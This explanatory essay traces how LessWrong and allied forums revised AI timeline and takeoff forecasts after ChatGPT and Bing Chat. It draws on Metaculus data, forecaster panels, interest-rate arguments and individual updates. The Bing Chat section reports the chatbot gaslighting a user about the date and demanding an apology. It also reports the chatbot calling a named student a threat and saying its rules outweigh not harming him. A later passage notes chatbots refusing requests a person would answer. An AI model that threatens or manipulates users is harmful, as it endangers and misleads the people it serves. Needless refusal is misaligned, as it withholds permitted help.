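# How LessWrong revised its AI timelines and takeoff views after ChatGPT and Bing Chat, December 2022 to February 2023

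## The two chatbots and what LessWrong expected before them

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in 2009. In the winter of 2022–23 its members argued at length about two chatbots. The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, and within about a week users were posting conversations in which its replies insulted or threatened them. Forum members wanted to know whether these systems meant that human-level AI was closer than they had thought, and how fast AI would advance once it was close.

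Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The Alignment Forum is LessWrong's sister site for technical work on making advanced AI do what people intend. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. When Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, revised her AI forecast on LessWrong in August 2022, Stein-Perlman (2022) shared it with EA Forum readers almost at once in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Foundation staff, employees of AI companies and pseudonymous hobbyists all wrote on these sites and read one another, so agreement between the forums is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Their views could also affect funding, since Open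 Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably held most of the funding in the field, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### How the chatbots were made

A chatbot of 2022 started as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model could continue almost any text plausibly, but it was an unreliable assistant because the text after a question on a web page is often another question.

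*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, which had three steps. First, the researchers hired 40 contractors and collected good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from customers and from the contractors themselves. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, by training it further on these examples. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Training on people's preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

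Contractors preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of plain GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). When the two models were the same size, contractors chose the trained model's answer 85% of the time. But the training also lowered scores on several standard language tests, and the researchers had to mix some of the original text prediction back in to recover most of the loss. A model could therefore become far more impressive to use with little or no gain in underlying ability, so the experience of using a new chatbot is hard to interpret as evidence about progress.

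ChatGPT came out of the same process with small changes. OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch that its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. The underlying model was from the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. Developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 since 2020 and to a GPT-3.5 model for months before ChatGPT, although OpenAI did not at first tell them that the model was no longer GPT-3. ChatGPT added the training in dialogue and gave the general public a free web page on which to try the technology. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who shortened his estimate after using ChatGPT, attributed the change to his earlier ignorance and not to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5.

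OpenAI openly acknowledged that ChatGPT wrote plausible nonsense, and that it could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. These faults arose partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.

### From ChatGPT's release to Bing Chat's limits

On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft did not disclose the sum. Two weeks later Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of its new search engine, with a chat window that could search the web and use the results in its replies. Microsoft described the underlying model only as a next-generation one from OpenAI, "more powerful than ChatGPT". By April Microsoft (2023) was calling it GPT-4, but in February LessWrong's members had to guess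 what the model was and how OpenAI and Microsoft had trained it, and their guesses differed.

On 15 February, the programmer Simon Willison gathered the early conversations with Bing Chat in *Bing* (Willison, 2023). In one, taken from the discussion site Reddit, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 but said the film, due in December 2022, had not come out. When the user objected, it changed the year to 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and finally asked for an apology. One reply included the lines "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing." Willison thought the screenshots were genuine because they matched other reports and the user's posting history looked ordinary.

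The second case alarmed people more. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had tweeted about the chatbot's internal rules, gave his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. Bing Chat searched the web, and its reply mentioned his studies and recent tweets. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and added, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The chatbot had no means of harming him, but it had used live information to connect a named person with what he had written about it. The original ChatGPT could not search the web.

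In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* linked this to a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*. The explanation fits the *Avatar* quarrel fairly well, but it fits the reply to von Hagen poorly because his message reads like the start of a conversation.

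On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). It raised the daily limit to 60 within days and to 100 on 24 February (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). The worst of the public episode lasted less than two weeks.

### Timelines and takeoff

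Forum members framed their disagreements in terms of timelines and takeoff. A *timeline* is a person's or group's probability distribution over when a defined level of AI will arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human work to AI that can do all of it and more, and the dispute is over how long that transition will take.

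Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the OpenAI paper on human feedback, was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay he made the view testable by predicting that the world economy would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At present a doubling takes about 25 years. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it. On this view, the world would look very strange for some years before AI surpassed people at everything.

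Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, and his favourite evidence was human evolution. He argued that our ancestors' brains changed in fairly modest steps, yet chimpanzees don't have even a lesser version of human technology, because at some point a cluster of abilities arrived more or less together. An AI project might cross a similar threshold through one new method, while the economy still looked ordinary. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting for technological ability, whereas AI companies select for useful skills all the time and are unlikely to miss such large gains. They disagreed about whether general intelligence has a compact core that a developer can stumble upon, or consists of many skills that improve piecemeal.

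"Slow takeoff", the common name for Christiano's view, misleads people about dates. If AI speeds up research and growth for years before it reaches human level, the gradual world is ahead of the abrupt one until the abrupt one makes its leap. People with short timelines can hold either view. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff and an early date. He rarely gave numbers, but *Biological Anchors* mentions his half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, on 2030. Cotra expected AI to take over more and more of AI research, perhaps quickly, with no moment at which everything "snaps into place", and she still gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

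The two views differ over what should count as a warning. Anyone who expects a short timeline and a gradual takeoff should also expect useful, profitable AI products almost immediately, and should lengthen their timeline if none appear. On Yudkowsky's view, the absence of such products offers little reassurance.

### Forecasts before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT appeared, several of the forums' most-discussed forecasters had moved their dates earlier. They were forecasting different things, so the change within each row below is more informative than the differences between rows.

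| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Last median before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (August 2022) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | about 2050 (early 2020) | about 2029 (early 2022) |
| Eli Lifland | Transformative AI | about 2060 (2021) | about 2050 (July 2022) |
| *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | AI that could threaten humanity if misused or misaligned | about 2050 (after the Go program AlphaGo) | about 2030 (September 2022) |

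Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she took this to mean growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years, or growing about 32% a year. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It could exist for some time before growth reached that rate.

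Cotra's forecast carried the most weight because it was backed by a long report. That 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a model on the scale of the human brain, and when someone could afford it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from 15:85 to 35:65, a factor of about three. She was therefore treating everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

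Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar from an AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, to one that could automate most of AI research. If people need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI programmers make the field ten times faster, it will take only one year. She also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Surprisingly little of the change came from watching new models. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, which also influenced her, but she was unsure how much.

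Commenters objected to the lower bar. One pointed out that recent records on two of those benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), had come from fairly simple techniques and an enormous amount of computing. If computing is the bottleneck, replacing the human researchers would not speed up progress tenfold, because the computing would take just as long. This objection applies as much to takeoff as to dates, and Cotra's ten-to-one arithmetic does not account for it.

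Another complaint was that her forecast added almost four percentage points of probability a year from 2036 to 2040, then only one a year through the 2040s. Cotra defended the general pattern. She argued that spending on large training runs was growing very fast from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so the chance of success in any one year should be highest during the boom. Her critic accepted this but doubted that anyone could date the slowdown so exactly to 2040.

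She acknowledged social pressure to shorten her timelines. Friends and colleagues constantly told her they were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said the opposite. She also suspected that she had revised them too little, because a big revision would make her earlier judgement look worse. Writing four months before ChatGPT came out, she was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, and this had moved her towards longer timelines. She had expected to see assistants that wrote people's emails, or coding tools that excited programmers more than the existing ones did.

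The other forecasters' changes are less well documented. In 2018, Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. His median dates for both years, including roughly 2070 for 2018, are reconstructed from these chances. By November 2020, a few months after GPT-3, he gave even odds of a "point of no return" by 2030. Lifland had long discounted short timelines because he thought people who believe in them are the ones drawn to AI safety. He shortened his own in July 2022, after he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had shifted to much earlier AI dates that spring.

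*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an entry for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund, gives the fullest statement of the mood just before ChatGPT. It first points out that a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, does a fixed amount of computation for each token and so cannot divide arbitrarily large numbers in a single step. GPT-3 could nevertheless write working code. The essay argues that if such a limited design captures so much of what we call intelligence, the rest may need little more effort. The field also had alternatives if transformers failed, since a network of a different design had matched them at similar sizes. Money was coming in too, with the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rising from $0.66 billion in mid-2019 to $3.8 billion in mid-2022.

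The essay acknowledges that the revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a new market can boom and then flatten. The argument from constrained designs has a bigger weakness, because it shows that much ability took little effort to gain, but not how much more can be gained or how much effort that will take.

The essay's advice about consistency was sounder. It suggested that someone who now expects AGI in 2080 should work backwards through the last decade's surprises to find the date they would have given before them. If they would never have believed that date, 2080 is probably too late. People who had not been surprised at all should be able to predict what would happen next.

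## What forecasting crowds, panels and markets recorded

Metaculus has collected forecasts of AI dates from the public since 2020, so its record covers the months before and after ChatGPT's release. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines everyone's latest entry into one community distribution, giving more weight to recent entries. People quote the median of that distribution, but the spread around it is wide. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038.

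The median forecast can also move without anyone changing their mind, because new forecasters may disagree with earlier ones. The easier of the site's two main AI questions grew from about 20 forecasters in early 2020 to 747 by spring 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text, under which a single system has to do four things:

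- pass for human in the kind of conversation that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
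- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what is happening in the game, so four specialist programs merely joined together would not qualify. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

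The stricter question, about AGI, requires a machine to show expert knowledge across many fields, control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. Better chatbots are progress toward only some of these requirements.

### Readings from April 2022 to spring 2023

The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI fell sharply in April 2022. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported it as 2036 on 12 April, and Scott Alexander reported it as 2033 six days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Leong called it "AGI", but a six-year fall to 2036 fits only the easier question, on weakly general AI, where the forecast had been 2042.

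The blogger Bill Benzon began a log the next day in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and repeated it with a new reading in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). The December post refers to the arrival of "AGI", but the April post makes clear that Benzon was tracking weakly general AI. There are fewer readings for the stricter question, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives one for 31 October 2022. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives the readings for 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

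| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder, a year later |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | – | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | – | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | – | New Savanna |
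| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | in just over two years | in about ten years | Leong |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The forecast date for weakly general AI had already moved nearly 14 years earlier between April and June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched. Nine days after the launch, Benzon wondered whether it had "moved the needle" and answered, "If so, not by much." The October forecast supports Benzon's answer.

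Between the end of October and late March, however, the stricter date moved about seven years earlier, and between December and March the easier one moved about two years earlier. ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 all came out in those five months, and without a reading from January or February, it is impossible to tell how much of the change to attribute to each.

The April fall puzzled Alexander. It coincided with three announcements: DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose results suggested that developers had been training language models inefficiently. He doubted that these mattered more than GPT-3 had, yet the forecast had "used up half our remaining AI timeline". Another possible cause was a despairing essay that Yudkowsky had posted on LessWrong that month. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters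 read LessWrong, so their forecasts were not an independent check on the forum's mood. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of an insular group take one another's alarm as evidence.

### The dispute over the trend

In a comment on Leong's March post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the AGI forecasts since 2020. On that line, the expected date of AGI moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year and would match the current date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given 6.5 years per calendar year and a match in June 2025.

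Suppose a forecast puts AGI *g* years away, and the forecast date moves *s* years earlier with each year that passes. The present also moves forward one year, so the gap shrinks by 1 + *s* years annually and closes after *g*/(1 + *s*) years. With Leong's gap of about ten years and a rate of 5.5, that is 10/6.5, or about a year and a half, which gives autumn 2024. Gabe M's line met the present a year later, in October 2025, because it fitted the recent data badly. Traced back to the day of Leong's post, the line put AGI in late 2039, more than six years later than the site's forecast.

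The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that the forecasts formed an upside-down V, moving later throughout 2021 and then earlier. Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, and the rate at which the forecast date moved earlier rose to 16 years per year. Since one year also passes each year, the remaining 10 years would shrink to zero in 10/17 of a year, or about seven months. That made the extrapolated date for AGI 31 October 2023.

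Another commenter, dsj, thought that choosing to fit a line had predetermined the result. The same points could show one steep drop in early 2022 and little trend since, leaving no rate to extrapolate. The table is evidence against part of this, since the stricter date fell from 2040 to about 2033 after October. But dsj was right to distrust the extrapolation. In late October 2025, just after the gentler line projected that the forecast date would meet the current date, the AGI forecast was June 2033, hardly changed since Leong's post, according to the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which also displayed it.

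If the trend had been predictable, it would have counted against the forecasters. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 but is certain to say 50% next year. They should already say 50%, because whatever will persuade them then should persuade them now. If they are equally likely to end up at 50% or 10%, they should say 30%, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This rule doesn't apply exactly to medians. But each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, which by itself pushes the median later, so a steady and foreseeable shift towards earlier dates is odd. Barnett remarked that almost everyone was shortening their timelines, so individuals may also have been changing their forecasts in a predictable direction.

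The steep slide in forecasts may not have been foreseeable, even if it looks obvious on a chart. A forecaster who extrapolated the 2021 trend would have moved their forecast later just before the slide began, while following the 2022 trend to its end would have meant expecting AGI by the end of October.

An anonymous commenter offered a different defence, arguing that insiders had used GPT-3 years earlier and could have changed their minds then. The public had heard equally breathless claims about IBM's question-answering system Watson, and could tell the difference only by trying a chatbot themselves. This is a fair excuse for people who first used a language model in December 2022, but it explains little about Metaculus, where the largest recorded drop came before ChatGPT.

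Another commenter, Christopher King, thought the site's forecasts contradicted one another. On a third question, about how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, the median was 42.6 months. Adding that to the date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence at roughly the end of 2028, about four years before the site expected ordinary AGI. Someone replied that the criteria differed, but King answered that the criteria still implied a longer gap. Part of the mismatch may be an artefact, because the median of a total is usually later than the sum of the medians when both distributions have long tails, and because different people answer each question. Even so, a four-year contradiction is a reason not to read much into a shift of a few months.

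### Where the two questions stand in late 2026

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for 3 September 2027, AGI for 8 November 2030, and a gap of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. These figures still place superintelligence before AGI, but only by about ten months.

In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, within two months of the date Benzon copied down nine days after ChatGPT's release. In between, the forecast had moved to January 2026 in the spring of 2023. AI had improved enormously since Benzon recorded the date, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

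The criteria explain much of this. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Companies have little reason to make their commercial chatbots play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the chatbots give themselves away in a Turing test by refusing requests that a person would answer. The forecast date is therefore partly a guess about when someone will run and publish a particular set of tests. Looser definitions cause the opposite problem. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither offered a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

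### Panels of selected forecasters

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, most of whom joined because of their track records on public forecasting sites. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, trusted Samotsvety much more than Metaculus on AI risk. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had put in as much work as it takes to read one long report on the subject.

Samotsvety's forecasters met on 21 January 2023 to revise their AGI dates at the request of Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who has better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. Eight forecasters gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average of their median years was 2041. Six of the eight medians fell between 2034 and 2039,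 and the other two, 2050 and 2060, raised the average.

In 2022 the group had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Some of the apparent rise to even odds by 2041 may come from a change in the definition of AGI. The earlier question required AI to transform the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, while the newer one required a machine to pass for a well-informed person, which might happen much sooner.

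The forecasters gave three reasons for the shift. They had spent more time on the arguments, including how much to correct for hearing mostly from people who worry about AI. They were relying less on general formulas that estimate the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have tried without success, and more on picturing AI progress year by year, allowing for a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also used the newest systems, seen what others were building with them, and heard that Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. Only the last reason has much to do with that winter's events, and the forecasters didn't say how much of the change it explained. Their good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

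A much larger panel expected advanced AI far later. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts in AI or other risks. According to Hadshar, when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Metaculus's forecast for AGI that day was 2040, even though its criteria were harder to meet.

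The institute then surveyed the participants between November 2022 and February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. For transformative AI by 2070, the figures were 3.8% and 16%. "Transformative" meant world economic growth of more than 15% in a year, about half the rate Cotra had in mind.

These numbers cannot show what ChatGPT changed, because most of the questions were new. Both the tournament and the survey included a question on whether growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, which shows no sign of alarm, although some may have answered the survey before ChatGPT came out. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 in the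 survey.

The survey answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters thought such growth slightly more likely by 2070 than by 2100, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with other forecasters, and small changes in wording seem to have affected the answers a great deal.

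A reply under *The case for AGI by 2030* dismisses the tournament's superforecasters as weak evidence because they answered before ChatGPT, badly misjudged the growth of computing, and had proved their skill on near-term politics. The timing objection does not fit the survey, part of which came after ChatGPT. The worry about their expertise has held up better. Todd scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

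### What interest rates implied

On 10 January 2023, *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) looked for evidence from people with money at stake. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors. The post argued that transformative AI would either make everyone much richer or put them at risk of extinction. In both cases people have less reason to save for the distant future, and when they save less, borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

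In the standard formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly *ρ* + *m* + *θg*. Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1 and everyone knows that growth will jump from 2% to 30% for the last ten years of a 30-year loan, the rate for those ten years rises by 28 percentage points, and the average over the whole loan rises by about nine. If the boom is only a possibility, the effect is smaller, but a serious chance of one should still visibly raise the rate.

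Halperin and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Their argument did not depend on ChatGPT, and it concerned the level of investors' expectations rather than any recent change in them.

The main reply on the forums was that nobody gets rich by correcting interest rates. An investor who bets on transformative AI ties up money until it arrives, and by then is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. It makes more sense to spend more now, but one person's spending cannot move the world's interest rates. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, added that investment firms pay analysts to find mispriced shares, but no one pays them to find out whether the chance of the world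 ending is 1% or 10%.

The reply is weaker if belief in short timelines spreads gradually. An investor who bets that long-term rates will rise can then profit as soon as other investors also expect short timelines, years before the AI exists. But the investor has to predict when that will happen and pay to hold the bet until then. Low rates in January 2023 are good evidence that the owners of most of the world's wealth were not acting on short timelines, but much weaker evidence that they had considered the question, since financial analysts hardly discussed AGI at the time.

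## Why people revised their timelines and takeoff models after ChatGPT

Crowd forecasts and interest rates include few explanations. Matthew Barnett explained why he revised his timelines in *Updating my AI timelines*, published on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. His explanation is especially useful because he had bet money against short timelines that spring.

### Barnett's bet and his change of mind

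In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave AI a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The post was later retracted, but Barnett and Besiroglu had already responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. Four milestones were high scores on tests: MMLU, MATH, a programming benchmark called APPS, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run large enough to cost about $1 billion, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One person accepted the 2026 bet, staking $500 against their $500, and another accepted the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500.

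Few others accepted, but that is weak evidence of what forum members believed, because the winnings might come too late to be useful, as with a bet on interest rates.

Barnett soon lost confidence in the milestones. When a new model did far better on MATH, he downloaded the questions and found that many were routine exercises. He later found similar faults in almost all the other milestones. For example, random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and APPS sometimes accepted incorrect programs. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought was sound. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett thought he would very probably lose but had not lost yet. His concession therefore reflected his judgment of the benchmarks he had chosen, and he still saw a "huge gap" between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy.

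His December post gave five reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner:

- He had thought language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin the result. Using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this was about as hard as summarising a document, where they were already making good progress.
- He had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition, which favoured much later dates.
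- He had thought more about how AI might speed up AI research.
- He had underestimated the gains from scaling, and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion.
- Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines, and he thought this deserved some weight even after a discount for bandwagon effects.

Barnett also cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Only the first of his reasons involves ChatGPT, and he attributed even that one to his own earlier ignorance. He had built a model in 2021 that forecast human-level language models by 2030, and he now thought he should have believed it.

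Barnett's milestone for transformative AI was the first year of world economic growth above 30%, or a similarly significant event. His new median was 2047, and his mode, the most likely year, was around 2035. He later said his previous median for a change this radical had been about 2070.

Barnett's own median was ten years later than his model's because of things the model left out. He allowed a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". If transformative AI takes a very long time to arrive in that case, the overall median is the date by which the model gives a probability of 50/85, or about 59%, instead of 50%. The model's distribution had a long tail of late dates, so those nine extra points move the median several years later. Regulation, wars and other catastrophes add further delay. The mode moves less because Barnett thought there was a good chance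 of no major delay. Without such setbacks, he would "weakly bet" on transformative AI before 2039.

Commenters questioned the delays. One argued that regulation would mostly slow the use of AI across the economy and do little to postpone AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Barnett agreed that dangerous AI could come well before 30% growth, so his 2047 date was not a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. Another commenter calculated that a 100% tax on AI chips would delay progress by only months, because the effective computing available for AI was doubling more than once a year. A third thought there was a more than 10% chance of controls that would cut the largest developers' computing by 99%. Such a cut would undo between six and seven doublings, or at most about six and a half years of growth at that pace. A delay at the upper end of Barnett's range would therefore require drastic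 controls.

### Was ChatGPT new evidence?

On the day Barnett posted, Leong (2022) asked the EA Forum, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* Peter Wildeford replied that GPT-3, especially after its training on human feedback, could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, but that it took "more intentional wrangling". Geoffrey Miller, who teaches psychology, agreed and kept his AGI date, but expected narrower AI to disrupt education sooner, since ChatGPT could do about 80% of the work on some of his assignments. Leong's date barely moved, although short timelines now felt "a lot more real". Another commenter suspected that most people on the forum had "just vibes" rather than timelines.

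Barnett agreed with Wildeford about the technology but still changed his mind. He had tried to make GPT-3 hold a conversation and got incoherent or superficial replies. He learned from ChatGPT that the underlying abilities were near the top of the range he had thought possible, and he said this changed his views more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model.

That is a reasonable way to treat old facts one has just learned, but they should shorten a timeline by less than a real jump in ability would. If GPT-3 was already this capable in 2020, models were better then than Barnett had thought, but they had also improved less since. People like Wildeford, who already knew what the older models could do, had little reason to update.

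Some commenters thought ChatGPT was better than its predecessors. One had asked text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT-3.5 model, whether a window broken by two people throwing rocks at the same moment would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. The model gave nonsense answers half the time, while ChatGPT handled the question well. In another puzzle, a slow, unfit policeman chasing a fast thief slips on spilled oil, and the older model wrongly answered that he would have caught the thief if the floor had been dry. Someone later ran both puzzles on several models. This time text-davinci-002 got the window puzzle right and the policeman puzzle wrong, as did text-davinci-003, which came out only days before ChatGPT. With two puzzles and two attempts at each, luck could explain most of the differences. An EA Forum member who tested the two older models on trivia questions found text-davinci-003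 only "a bit better".

One commenter, whose median date for AGI already fell between 2032 and 2042, kept that date but concluded that the risk had gone up. This commenter thought that AGI lacked one component, a way for models to generate their own good training data. Researchers might have found a principled method for this that also made AI easier to align with human intentions. After ChatGPT, the commenter thought that ordinary language models, with some fine-tuning and a longer memory, might manage without such a method. AGI would then arrive on the same schedule but be less safe.

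A median also doesn't show changes at the early end of a forecast. *Shortening Timelines*, a post subtitled "There's No Buffer Anymore", describes such a change. The author's median for AGI had moved from the 2040s to the 2030s, which the post treats as minor. But a year earlier the author had been confident that AGI would not arrive before 2029, and four months earlier that it would not arrive before July 2027. Now the author could not rule out AGI arriving at any time, although they still put the chance of it arriving by 2029 at only about 3%. The post attributes the revision only to "recent events", but a reply about "the ChatGPT impressiveness we are witnessing" shows that the discussion took place after ChatGPT's launch.

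Losing those buffer years matters to anyone who was using them as an excuse to put off preparing. But going from "essentially no chance" to 3% may only correct earlier overconfidence. According to the post itself, everyone's revisions, including its author's, kept going in the same direction, which suggests bias.

### An argument about 2026

The longest exchange under Barnett's post produced unusually testable claims. A sceptic predicted that events over the next few years would contradict the typical LessWrong timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a story in 2021 describing the years up to 2026, and he asked the sceptic which parts of it they disputed.

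The sceptic complained that no GPT model could yet "order me a USB stick online", and doubted that such tools would do any task autonomously by 2024. Kokotajlo expected a model to be able to order the USB stick by then. He also expected useful "bureaucracies", in which many copies of a model divide up a job and pass work to one another. The sceptic thought the copies would lose track of the task and repeat themselves.

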